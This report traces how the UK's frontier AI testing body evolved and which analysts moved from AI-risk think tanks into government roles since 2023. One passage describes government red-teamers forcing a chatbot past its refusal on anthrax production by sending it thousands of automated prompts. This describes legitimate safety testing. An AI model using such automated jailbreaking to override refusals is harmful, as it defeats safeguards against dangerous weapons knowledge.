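# Policy staff moving from UK AI risk think tanks into government since 2023

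## Which government bodies and think tanks are involved?

Since 2023 the British government has employed its own specialists to test the most capable AI systems, which ministers called "frontier AI", for dangerous abilities. The body that does this testing is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). A handful of British research organisations worked on severe or catastrophic harm from AI before the government took up the subject. A few of their analysts later took roles in government, and some people moved the other way. The government bodies changed name several times in three years and changed department once, so the same team can appear under different names in different records.

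### From taskforce to institute

The first team was the Foundation Model Taskforce, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was created in 2023. Foundation models are large AI systems that can serve many different uses. In June of that year the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, the taskforce's chair. According to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the team had an initial £100 million, and its chair reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers wanted the taskforce to work with the speed and delegated authority of the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce.

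On 7 September 2023 the team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. According to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. Eleven weeks later the Taskforce claimed over 50 years of collective experience in the field. That figure adds together individual careers, most of them spent elsewhere, so it reflects recruitment rather than the Taskforce's own work. Ollie Ilott, who had run the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office, became director.

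The Taskforce was constitutionally an ordinary part of DSIT, though it called itself a start-up inside government. People who joined it worked in DSIT. The department's permanent secretary answered for its spending, and DSIT ministers answered for it in Parliament.

In November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper for Parliament, gave the new body the functions of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on making them safe, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation is a thorough test of what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold. The first tests were to cover abilities that would help an attacker (in cyber crime or with biological weapons, for example), effects on society such as manipulation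 and bias, weak safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system.

### The new name of 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. He argued that the new name fitted what most people would expect such an institute to do, and said its staff were scientists who did not decide what counts as bias or discrimination (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, released the same day, announced a criminal misuse team to be run jointly with the Home Office and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

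Kyle also said that the Institute's work would not change. This is only partly right, since the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test. The subjects that most concern the think tanks changed less. Kyle named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the loss of human control as the Institute's work, and all of these had been in the original plan. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee them if they do not) among its research areas.

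By then AISI reported £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Outside estimates of its total staff vary. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, gave roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which hired its chief executive from AISI, wrote that AISI had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff". The larger figure fits better with AISI's own count, which leaves out policy, operations and strategy staff. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

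### New leaders, and the end of DSIT

Ilott led the Institute until 2025. That August he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, overseeing both the Institute and the department's work on AI opportunities, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. In the same month the Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The AI policy publication Transformer then reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Ilott at the Institute. Transformer took the appointment as a sign that the Institute's focus on national security would last.

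A larger change followed in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced that DSIT's functions would go to other departments. AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and AISI itself went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. In August, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, published by the trade outlet UKTN, described DSIT as "now scrapped".

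Two days later a government press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, described AISI as part of the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two descriptions are compatible, since this new office combines No. 10 with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November 2026, AISI's website footer still described it as part of DSIT.

The same press release announced an AI Taskforce, which is separate from the Taskforce of 2023. The new taskforce directs the government's AI strategy, aims to increase growth and improve public services, and does not test models. Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs it, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is its political lead. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ilott is its senior official.

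UKTN also named Henry de Zoete as AISI's new director, replacing Beaumont, who was returning to GCHQ, and Nate Burnikell as its new chief strategy officer. AISI has since confirmed that both are in post, introducing them as its Directors when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November 2026.

Burnikell had already been Head of Safety in the original Foundation Model Taskforce and later ran AISI's research teams, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. De Zoete had been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024, and in that role he led the work to set up AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. In September, the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would give up both her full-time posts at the end of that month and become AISI's Vice-Chair and Security Advisor to the new AI Taskforce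 (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that Hogarth, still AISI's chair in July 2026, had warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

### Testing models and making policy

DSIT had separate units for examining AI systems and for preparing AI law. The policy side, the older of the two, began as the Office for AI, whose work later passed to DSIT's AI policy directorate. In 2023 Sam Cannicott led the Office, which was responsible for AI policy, including that year's white paper on AI regulation, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*. His team was also helping to establish the Foundation Model Taskforce. Officials in such a unit draft proposals, consult companies and the public, advise ministers and prepare any legislation ministers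 want.

AISI's main work is technical. New York Times journalists watched four of its specialists try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When the system refused, the specialists ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. AISI shares such findings with the company concerned, which tries to fix the fault. In its 2023 paper, DSIT wrote that the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The Institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one, but its results were to inform policy made by others.

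Policy work and AISI were never completely separate. London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot* lists both policy on frontier technologies and oversight of AISI among Ilott's duties as director general. Some of AISI's own staff also did policy work. Antony Declercq, its head of institutional strategy, led the government's work on the design of institutions for AI security regulation, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. The contributor page *Oliver Jones* at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, lists him as both AISI's deputy director for international AI policy and a deputy director at DSIT with the same brief. A post at AISI therefore doesn't show that its holder tested models, since a policy analyst could move there and keep doing policy work.

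Since July 2026 the two kinds of work have been more closely linked, at least for strategy. AISI and the AI Taskforce belong to the same office, and ministers have begun to ask AISI for more than test results. The government said in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

It is less clear which department will be responsible for AI regulation. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that it would go to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet does not mention AI regulation by name under any department. Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, which is consistent with the two sharing responsibility but does not confirm it.

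### The think tanks

An AI risk think tank is a policy research organisation whose AI work focuses on severe or catastrophic harm. The three British bodies most relevant here are much smaller than AISI, with staff in the dozens at most, and depend heavily on philanthropic money.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is the think tank whose methods are closest to Whitehall's. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, both former civil servants, set it up in London around 2020 to improve how the government handles extreme risks. It covers AI, biological threats and government risk management in general, mainly through reports and direct advice to officials. In 2021 it published *Future Proof*, a set of proposals on extreme risks written with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In 2024 it urged the government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Its donors have included the Survival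 and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of a research group that Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It became an independent non-profit organisation in 2021. Its researchers write on questions such as how governments might regulate the developers of frontier AI and what companies should do before they release a model. GovAI also runs fellowships of about three months for newcomers to the field, so "GovAI" on a CV may refer to a short fellowship or a staff job. Its main funder has been Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large American grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does most good.

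Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is the oldest of the three. Tallinn, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price founded it in 2012 to study dangers that could end or cripple human civilisation, including AI, engineered pandemics and environmental collapse. Its funding comes from research grants and donations, some of them from Tallinn. Critics have objected to the think tanks' reliance on a small group of donors.

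### Neighbouring bodies

The Cambridge centre is a borderline case, because it is part of a university and its researchers are academics. It belongs with the think tanks because of its subject and its policy work, which set it apart from an ordinary university department. Yarin Gal moved from a university when he joined the Taskforce as research director in 2023, since he came from an Oxford machine learning group and kept his associate professorship. De Zoete's case is harder to place because, between working in Downing Street and returning to AISI, he was a senior adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university programme that works on much the same questions as GovAI.

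AI companies are also a separate category, even where the job was in policy. Leung, for example, led the governance team at OpenAI before she joined the government. Charities that advise donors, such as Longview Philanthropy in London, may help to finance think tanks, but they mainly produce advice on giving, not policy research. Technical non-profits such as Redwood Research, an American AI safety laboratory, do experiments. The definition also excludes think tanks that work on other subjects, such as the Institute for Government, which studies how government works. Ilott was once a researcher there.

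In its 2023 progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce named five organisations where its researchers had gained experience. Two are companies, Microsoft and DeepMind, and three are American research bodies, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. None is a British policy think tank. AISI's description of its policy, operations and strategy teams in 2026 mentions No. 10, the national security community, start-ups and large companies, but no think tank. Such summaries leave out individuals, and the Taskforce's list covered only its researchers, so neither rules out hires from CLTR or GovAI.

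## Which moves from think tanks into government are documented?

The best-documented move is that of Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), who took an advisory role at DSIT in autumn 2023. She worked there one day a week and kept her job at CLTR. GovAI also sent people to DSIT, and some of its former fellows took full-time jobs at AISI, but GovAI did not name them. Jade Leung, who rose higher in government than anyone else considered here, had helped found GovAI but joined AISI from OpenAI.

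A move counts as documented below only if the person's organisation, the government or an established news outlet has put it on record. Profiles on networking sites and remarks on forums are not enough, because a mistaken entry would misstate a real person's career. Advising officials from outside government, as CLTR and GovAI both did through memos or briefs in this period, does not count as a move.

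### A secondment of one day a week

Whittlestone has a doctorate in behavioural science and began working on AI policy in 2018. Before joining CLTR, she held academic posts at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. TIME profiled her ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, before she took a government post, and reported that she spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical details behind AI policy.

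The evidence that she took up the post comes from her employer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Its article *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* says she "has taken on a 1 day/week secondment" to DSIT to advise on the government's approach to regulation. A secondment is a temporary posting during which the home organisation remains the employer. The Centre's online news list dates the article to 14 November 2023, twelve days after the summit closed, and the words "has taken on" show that the arrangement was already in place. DSIT has not published its own notice of the secondment, as far as the public record shows, but an employer is a reliable source on where its own head of AI policy works.

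Whittlestone's start date at DSIT is less clear. She attended the first day of the summit, on 1 November, and CLTR described her in its account as its head of AI policy. She held that job throughout, so CLTR would naturally have described her that way whether or not she had already started at DSIT.

CLTR described her subject as regulation, which places her on the policy side of DSIT and not among the people who tested AI models. Her colleagues named the department as the host and did not mention the Frontier AI Taskforce or the new AI Safety Institute, so she does not belong in a count of former think tank staff at AISI. CLTR did not identify any document or decision she worked on at DSIT.

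Around the summit, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a 50-page paper on nine practices that AI companies could adopt. CLTR, working from outside government, contributed to parts of it and reviewed others, especially on how companies should report on their models, share information and govern risk. These subjects are close to regulation, but CLTR presented the contribution as its own and did not connect it to the secondment.

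No published source gives an end date for Whittlestone's secondment. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work*, an update covering March to May 2024, the think tank was still advising policy teams across DSIT on several aspects of frontier AI regulation. It had also finished a brief for the department on how frontier AI developers should govern risk. The secondment may have been part of this advice, or it may have already ended, with the think tank advising from outside. The think tank's staff list, *Our Team*, still had Whittlestone as Head of AI Policy in May 2024, but this doesn't show that the secondment had ended, because a secondee keeps the home post.

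On the longest reading, the arrangement ran one day a week from mid-November 2023 to the end of May 2024, which comes to about 28 working days, or less than six weeks of full-time work. That total measures how much staff time DSIT obtained from CLTR by this route, but it is a poor measure of how much an adviser influences policy.

CLTR also published a response to the government's update on AI regulation on 7 February 2024. At the time, its head of AI policy held, or had recently held, a part-time role at DSIT in the same policy area. Neither CLTR nor DSIT has published the terms of the secondment, so it is unclear whether DSIT placed conditions on this overlap.

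### People from GovAI

GovAI supported DSIT "with implementation capacity through secondments", according to its *Annual Report 2023*, which also covers the first three months of 2024. The plural means there were at least two, but the report doesn't include the names of the staff, the dates, the teams or the total number.

"Implementation capacity" suggests that GovAI's secondees were extra staff for carrying out work ministers had already decided on, whereas Whittlestone advised on what the government's approach to regulation should be. In the autumn of 2023 the department was preparing the first global summit on AI safety and turning the Taskforce into an institute, but GovAI did not state which of these its secondees worked on.

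One official document, a 2023 register published by DSIT, confirms the practice from the government's side. In it, people whom ministers appoint to public roles declare private interests that might conflict with their duties, as they are required to do. One entry records that a GovAI researcher had recently gone on secondment to the department and that the secondment had since ended, so it was probably short. The register does not name the researcher. This may well be one of the secondees in GovAI's report, so adding the two records together could count the same person twice.

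In GovAI's account, only former fellows clearly took government jobs rather than temporary placements. GovAI's three-month fellowship had 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Some went on to full-time roles in government, "including at the UK AI Safety Institute". Others joined think tanks such as RAND in the US, or AI companies such as Google DeepMind.

It is doubtful whether these fellows count as think tank staff. Someone who spent a summer on a research project at GovAI between a degree and a first job did not leave a think tank career for the civil service. It is also unknown whether the fellows who went to AISI did policy or technical work there. However, GovAI considers placing people part of its purpose, so it had reason to mention these moves. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in the same report that governments and companies were struggling to hire experts and that GovAI develops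 and places "AI governance talent" to reduce the shortage.

GovAI's permanent staff mostly went elsewhere. The report describes three notable departures since the previous update. Anne le Roux, head of partnerships, and Emma Bluemke, research manager, joined the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, a specialist in the computing power behind AI, went to RAND. GovAI also singled out three research scholars from the first cohort of its one-year visiting positions. One was leading a team at the British think tank Demos, another was heading a major workstream at RAND, and the third had founded an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers. None of the six went to the British government. GovAI chose these examples and did not list every leaver, but they suggest that its people reached government more through short placements and early-career jobs than through the departure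 of established staff.

Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, was on secondment to the Cabinet Office as a Senior Policy Specialist in 2022, before the Taskforce existed. His case falls outside the period, but it shows that secondment from a think tank to government was already possible when ministers took up frontier AI in 2023.

### Indirect and borderline cases

Leung's career is the most important of these because of the posts she reached. She helped found GovAI, then worked at OpenAI, and later became AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She is now AISI's Vice-Chair.

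Whether this is a move from a think tank depends on how far back one looks. The AI Security Institute introduces her by her job at OpenAI, and counting only the last employer would make her a hire from industry. Counting every past affiliation would link her to GovAI, but it would also bring in anyone in government who had once held a university post or a fellowship in the field. Counting only the last employer fits the question better, because she did not go directly from GovAI to government. Still, a list of people with a background in AI risk research who have held senior posts in Whitehall should include her.

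Whether Henry de Zoete, AISI's director since August 2026, counts as a move from a think tank depends on his time at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative between his two government jobs. The initiative is part of a university but has close ties to GovAI: its director, Robert Trager, was also GovAI's lead on international governance in 2024. But de Zoete's main career was elsewhere. UKTN described him as a long-term government adviser on AI, technology and investment, and as the founder of Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the American start-up programme Y Combinator in 2018. His appointment looks more like the return of a former Downing Street adviser than a hire from a think tank.

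Ben Clifford was a research scholar at GovAI in 2024. According to his GovAI biography from that year, he had worked with the British government on the AI Safety Summit and the AI Safety Institute. He was also project manager of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review of the evidence that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and in which thirty countries took part. GovAI does not specify whether his work with the government was a secondment, a contract or outside collaboration, so he is only a borderline case for the table.

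The register omits outside advisers, who form a much larger group. According to GovAI's report, for example, Heim has given policy and technical advice to several government agencies, including the British government. Counting such advice as a move would add most of the senior staff of both think tanks to the table, which would then no longer distinguish people who worked in a department from people who only advised it.

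### The case register

The table lists the direct, indirect and borderline cases since 2023. "First-hand" means the think tank or a government body published the information itself.

| Person | Organisation before government | Government role | Dates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | CLTR (still her employer during the secondment) | Adviser on AI regulation at DSIT, one day a week | In place by 14 November 2023; end date unknown | First-hand: Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
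| At least two people, names not public | GovAI | Secondees providing "implementation capacity" at DSIT | Between January 2023 and March 2024 | First-hand: GovAI |
| One researcher, name not public; may be among the secondees above | GovAI | Secondee at DSIT | Ended; exact dates unknown | First-hand: DSIT |
| Former fellows, number and names not public | GovAI, through a three-month fellowship | Full-time jobs in government, some at AISI | By spring 2024 | First-hand: GovAI |
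| Ben Clifford (borderline) | GovAI, as a research scholar | Work with government on the summit and AISI; terms unknown | By spring 2024 | First-hand: GovAI |
| Jade Leung (indirect) | OpenAI; earlier a co-founder of GovAI | Chief technology officer of AISI, later also the Prime Minister's AI adviser; now AISI's Vice-Chair | Adviser from August 2025; Vice-Chair from the end of September 2026 | First-hand for OpenAI and the AISI post: AI Security Institute |
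| Henry de Zoete (borderline) | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; earlier Downing Street | Director of AISI | August 2026 | Press: UKTN; later confirmed by AISI |

Whittlestone's is the only row in the table in which a named person went directly from a staff job at an AI risk think tank into a government role on known terms, and that role took up a fifth of her week. The table lists no direct moves from the Cambridge centre, whose only connection to it is that Whittlestone worked there before CLTR.

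### How large a share of policy staff?

The number of policy staff is not public, so any percentage depends on an assumption. AISI's published count covers only its technical staff, and DSIT's 2023 headcount covers the whole department, most of which did not work on AI.

The lowest count that the first-hand sources support is about four people by spring 2024: Whittlestone, two GovAI secondees and one former fellow at AISI. It drops to three if one of the secondees later took a job at AISI. A high estimate is harder to make, but the size of the fellowship sets a rough limit. GovAI's 2022 and 2023 intakes totalled 36 people, who went on to think tanks and companies as well as governments. If a quarter of them had joined AISI, which would be a lot given the range of destinations, that would be nine people, or twelve with Whittlestone and the two secondees.

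If AISI and DSIT's AI policy teams together had 100 policy staff at that time, the documented hires made up between 4 and 12 per cent of them. If they had 200, the share was 2 to 6 per cent. Both totals are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The upper figures also assume that every former fellow did policy work, which is unlikely at an institute that mainly does testing. The share of working time would be smaller still, since Whittlestone worked one-fifth of full time and at least one of the secondments from GovAI was probably short. A few per cent is a reasonable estimate for early 2024. Later intakes could have raised the share, as GovAI expected to host 37 fellows in 2024 alone.

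The AI Security Institute names No. 10 and large companies among the places its policy staff come from, but no think tank. It mentions non-profit organisations only in connection with its technical staff. This is consistent with think tanks supplying a small share of its policy staff. But an institute introducing itself to partners and possible recruits could leave out three or four people from a think tank without being inaccurate.

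In the Taskforce's progress report, published by DSIT in September 2023, Ian Hogarth appealed for researchers who could make technical assessments of the risks of frontier AI, and planned to expand the team tenfold. He was short of machine learning skills. Policy analysts were already available elsewhere in the civil service, and several published career histories show that AISI drew on them.

The biographies of two people who have worked at AISI, Tiffany Perry and Gabi Commatteo, don't include a think tank job. Perry became a policy adviser on national security and disclosure there after working at the Scotland Office, where she was private secretary to the Secretary of State and led on primary legislation, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Tiffany Perry*. Commatteo has worked on AI policy since 2021, first at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and then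 at DSIT, AISI and the medicines regulator. She wrote key parts of the 2023 white paper on AI regulation and developed policy for the Bletchley summit, according to Imperial College London's *2026 fellows*.

AISI's senior appointees had also worked in government before. Ollie Ilott, its founding director, worked on Brexit in the civil service from 2017 to 2020 and later led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's COVID Taskforce, according to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. His successor, Adam Beaumont, had held government roles since 2007, Transformer reported. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, had spent about a decade in various departments. Of the Institute's three directors so far, only de Zoete had any connection with an organisation resembling an AI risk think tank, and that connection began after his first period in government.

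These careers cannot be used to calculate a percentage because the sample is biased. Perry's and Commatteo's biographies are public because both women joined university fellowship programmes, and the Cambridge programme exists to connect officials with academics. Such sources will tend to show career civil servants. A former GovAI fellow in a junior post at AISI, without a university fellowship, may have no public biography.

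Organisations other than AI risk think tanks also had staff in DSIT. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that three sent senior people to work there: the Tony Blair Institute, the former Prime Minister's think tank and consultancy; the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation founded by the software billionaire Larry Ellison; and the British AI company Faculty. In one case, the Blair Institute hired the civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme and then seconded that person back to the same job. None of the three organisations centres its AI work on catastrophic harm, so the table excludes their staff. A count of all outside secondees in DSIT would combine them with people from CLTR and GovAI, and would be a poor measure of either group's influence.

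### What public biographies miss

Three biographies of Whittlestone describe her CLTR post and her earlier work at Cambridge but don't mention her secondment. They are GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone*, which lists her as an affiliate, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Jess Whittlestone*, and *Dr. Jess Whittlestone* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Although the secondment is the best-documented case in the register, its only first-hand source is half a sentence by her CLTR colleagues, near the end of a blog post about the summit, where they invited possible collaborators to get in touch.

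This omission is not improper or unusual, since short biographies list a person's main jobs and a role of one day a week is easy to leave out. GovAI did include Anderljung's 2022 secondment in its staff list, so practice varies. A biography that mentions no government post is therefore weak evidence that the person never held one, particularly a part-time one.

Secondees whose names are not public are even harder to trace. The DSIT register mentions one only because someone else had an interest to declare. Departments usually name their senior civil servants but not their junior ones, and former GovAI fellows, most of whom were new to the field, would usually have started in junior posts. Web pages also change as people leave, so AISI's current description of its leaders does not show who worked in its policy team in 2024 and has since moved on.

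Some gaps in the public record could make think tank people look like a larger share of AISI's staff than they were. Transformer noted that Beaumont, like many people who have worked in intelligence, has little presence online. AISI recruits from the national security community, so a count of its public biographies would miss many of those colleagues as well. Counting three months on a GovAI fellowship the same as several years on its staff can also inflate the number of think tank people.

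The government has published better information about some other outside appointees. In December 2025 DSIT was asked in a parliamentary question for the name, job title, pay, time commitment and expected end date of each of its direct ministerial appointees, whom ministers choose without the usual competition. Ian Murray, then a minister in the department, replied with a list, which is in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The question did not cover secondees or ordinary civil servants. A similar answer about secondments would have supplied the end date of Whittlestone's secondment and the number of GovAI's secondments.

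## Were the hires secondments, temporary posts or permanent jobs?

Where the terms of a direct move from an AI risk think tank into government are public, the move was a secondment, as with Jess Whittlestone of CLTR and the GovAI staff who worked at DSIT. The former GovAI fellows who went to AISI took full-time jobs, but GovAI did not report whether their contracts had an end date. None of the documented cases is known to have been a permanent civil service job.

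The route also determines who pays the person, whether the person has to compete for the post, and how much of the appointment the public can see.

### Open competition

People normally become civil servants by winning an advertised post. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires departments to select people on merit through fair and open competition, but allows exceptions. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, sets out the rules for applying this law in its *Recruitment Principles 2018*.

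A department sets the criteria for a job, then advertises it publicly, and anyone may apply. A panel of at least two people assesses the candidates against those criteria. A civil servant chairs the panel, except in the most senior competitions, where a Civil Service Commissioner does. The panel ranks everyone who could do the job, and the department must offer it to the top-ranked candidate. A minister can comment on the job description and meet those shortlisted, but cannot sit on the panel or add or remove candidates.

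Panel members must declare any prior knowledge of an applicant, which is likely to come up often in a field as small as AI risk policy. They may not favour or penalise candidates for their past or present affiliations. Years at CLTR can count as experience, but the employer's name alone should not affect an application.

Someone who wins a permanent post works for the department, draws a civil service salary and has no fixed leaving date. The Civil Service Code, which requires honesty, integrity, objectivity and impartiality, applies from the first day. Most recruits join through open competition. In 2024–25, departments recruited 56,194 people this way and appointed 4,498 by exception, about 7 per cent of the total, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report.

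Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at AISI, argued in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to identify niche technical talent in civil service competitions. The government seems to accept part of this criticism. In September 2026 PoliticsHome's *Government To Overhaul Civil Service Recruitment* reported that the Cabinet Secretary planned to replace "success profiles", the current method of assessing candidates, with a model that emphasises skills and expertise.

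### Fixed-term appointments

A fixed-term appointee is also a civil servant on the department's payroll, but the contract has an end date. Departments can fill such posts by open competition, and the Civil Service Commission expects them to do so whenever practical. If the need is urgent or the job is short, they can use Exception 1, for temporary appointments, to appoint someone without a competition for up to two years. Exception 4 has the same time limit and covers highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks, where a full competition would probably not find the right person in time.

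The two-year limit is fairly strict. A department needs the Commission's approval to keep someone longer, or to appoint the same person by exception again within 12 months. It can make an Exception 1 appointee permanent without a new open competition only in the most junior administrative grades, far below those of policy analysts. A think tank analyst who joined under Exception 1 would therefore have to leave after two years, get the Commission's approval to stay, or compete openly for a permanent post.

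GovAI's phrase "full-time roles" fits a permanent post, a fixed-term post won in competition, and a direct appointment under either exception.

### Secondments and the DSIT Fellowship

DSIT treats secondment as a form of recruitment into the civil service, so the Recruitment Principles apply. Secondees must follow the Civil Service Code but stay on their home organisation's payroll. Under Exception 3, a department can take a secondee for up to two years without a competition. Longer secondments need the Civil Service Commission's approval. Some departments hold a competition anyway, but the Commission still counts the appointment as an exception.

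The Commission's rules on senior secondments allow the home employer to pay some or all of the salary, and in practice the two organisations agree how much the department will refund. Neither CLTR nor GovAI has published such an agreement, so it is unknown whether DSIT paid for their staff or the think tanks, and indirectly their donors, did.

DSIT has published the terms of one scheme, its Expert Exchange Programme, which brings in people from industry, universities and elsewhere. For its fourth group, the DSIT Fellowship for 2026/27, the programme offered 12-month part-time secondments from autumn 2026. In the application brochure, DSIT promised to reimburse employers for the fellow's time up to the equivalent civil service pay band. It described the scheme to employers as "zero-cost", but they cover any salary above that band.

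The selection process for fellows was much lighter than a ranked competition. Applicants wrote a statement of up to 300 words and then had a "matching conversation" with the team that might host them. DSIT chose fellows for their experience, their fit with the placement and the likely impact of their work, and also considered the balance of the whole group.

Eligibility was narrower. Applicants had to be on an employer's payroll, which excluded consultants who own their company and pay themselves in dividends. They also needed a direct affiliation, such as a fellowship or award, with one of nine partner bodies. These are five academies (the Royal Society, the Royal Society of Edinburgh, the British Academy, the Academy of Medical Sciences and the Royal Academy of Engineering), three professional or learned societies for economics, computing and engineering, and the trade association techUK.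 None is an AI risk think tank, so an analyst at CLTR or GovAI could apply only with a personal affiliation to one of the nine. The early-career researchers who make up much of GovAI's intake would rarely have one.

The brochure listed 33 placements, eight of them on AI. The closest to the think tanks' subject was the Frontier AI Fellow, who would work outside AISI, in the Government Office for Science, which supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The fellow would advise on what AI systems can do, where the technology is heading, its opportunities and the controls needed to deploy it safely. They would also help the office use AI in its own work and support its contribution to cross-government work on AI risk and resilience, which AISI leads. In July 2026, between the May deadline and the planned start, the government announced the end of DSIT. It is unclear which fellowships went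 ahead.

Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth, an earlier secondee, worked part-time in a team in DSIT's AI policy directorate that assessed AI risks, and moved to AISI when the department reorganised. Her work there included methods for measuring harm from AI. Her case shows that a secondee can move from a policy team to AISI without a new appointment, so the first host team doesn't always show where someone ended up.

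Other schemes placed people in AISI. In the No10 Innovation Fellows' *Testimonials*, Ollie Ilott, then AISI's director, credited a fellow from the Downing Street scheme with leading the AISI cyber team's work on the first pre-release test of a frontier model. He did not name the fellow or their previous employer.

### Advisers without a civil service post

Some people help a department without joining the civil service. The Recruitment Principles govern civil service appointments and set no terms for outside expert advisers, paid or unpaid, whose hours, pay and confidentiality depend on their individual agreements. AISI reminds applicants in its job adverts that agency staff, self-employed contractors and the employees of outside contractors are not civil servants, even if they work in a department.

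Direct ministerial appointments are the more formal version of this role, and DSIT has published lists of the appointees and their interests. Informal advice, such as CLTR's briefs for DSIT, usually leaves no comparable record.

A part-time secondee works under an agreement between two employers and must follow the Civil Service Code, unlike a part-time adviser. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both may spend one day a week with the same officials. CLTR called Whittlestone's role a secondment, so she counts as a secondee.

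### AISI's faster hiring

The ordinary recruitment routes were a particular problem for AISI because the engineers and scientists it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI raised this with the Commission in 2024, and together they designed a pilot of "Class Approvals".

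A class approval lets a department make several exceptional appointments before it knows who the people will be, without asking the Commission about each one. The Commission sets the conditions in advance. For AISI, these covered the type of role and the recruitment process, including several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report on the people it hired. The Commission monitored the results, raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make, and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. AISI's candidates therefore still had to pass a selection process, but did not have to win an advertised, ranked competition.

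AISI needed a special arrangement because of its pay. Departments can normally apply the temporary exception themselves, but the Commission must approve any appointment by exception at or above Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, the rank of director. The same applies to junior staff whose salary reaches that band's minimum, which was £88,000 in March 2018. AISI's technical salaries often reach that level. *UX Engineer* (2024), the AI Safety Institute's advert for a user experience engineer, offered £85,000 to £115,000 for a contract of 12 to 24 months. The basic salary was £42,495 to £55,805, and an allowance roughly doubled it.

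The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 AISI appointees in its list for April to September 2025. All had 24-month temporary appointments under Exception 1, and none was a secondee. Their jobs included head of testing, head of alignment, research engineer and chief information security officer. No one on the list had a policy analyst's title. The Commission did not publish previous employers, so the list does not show whether any of the 15 came from a think tank.

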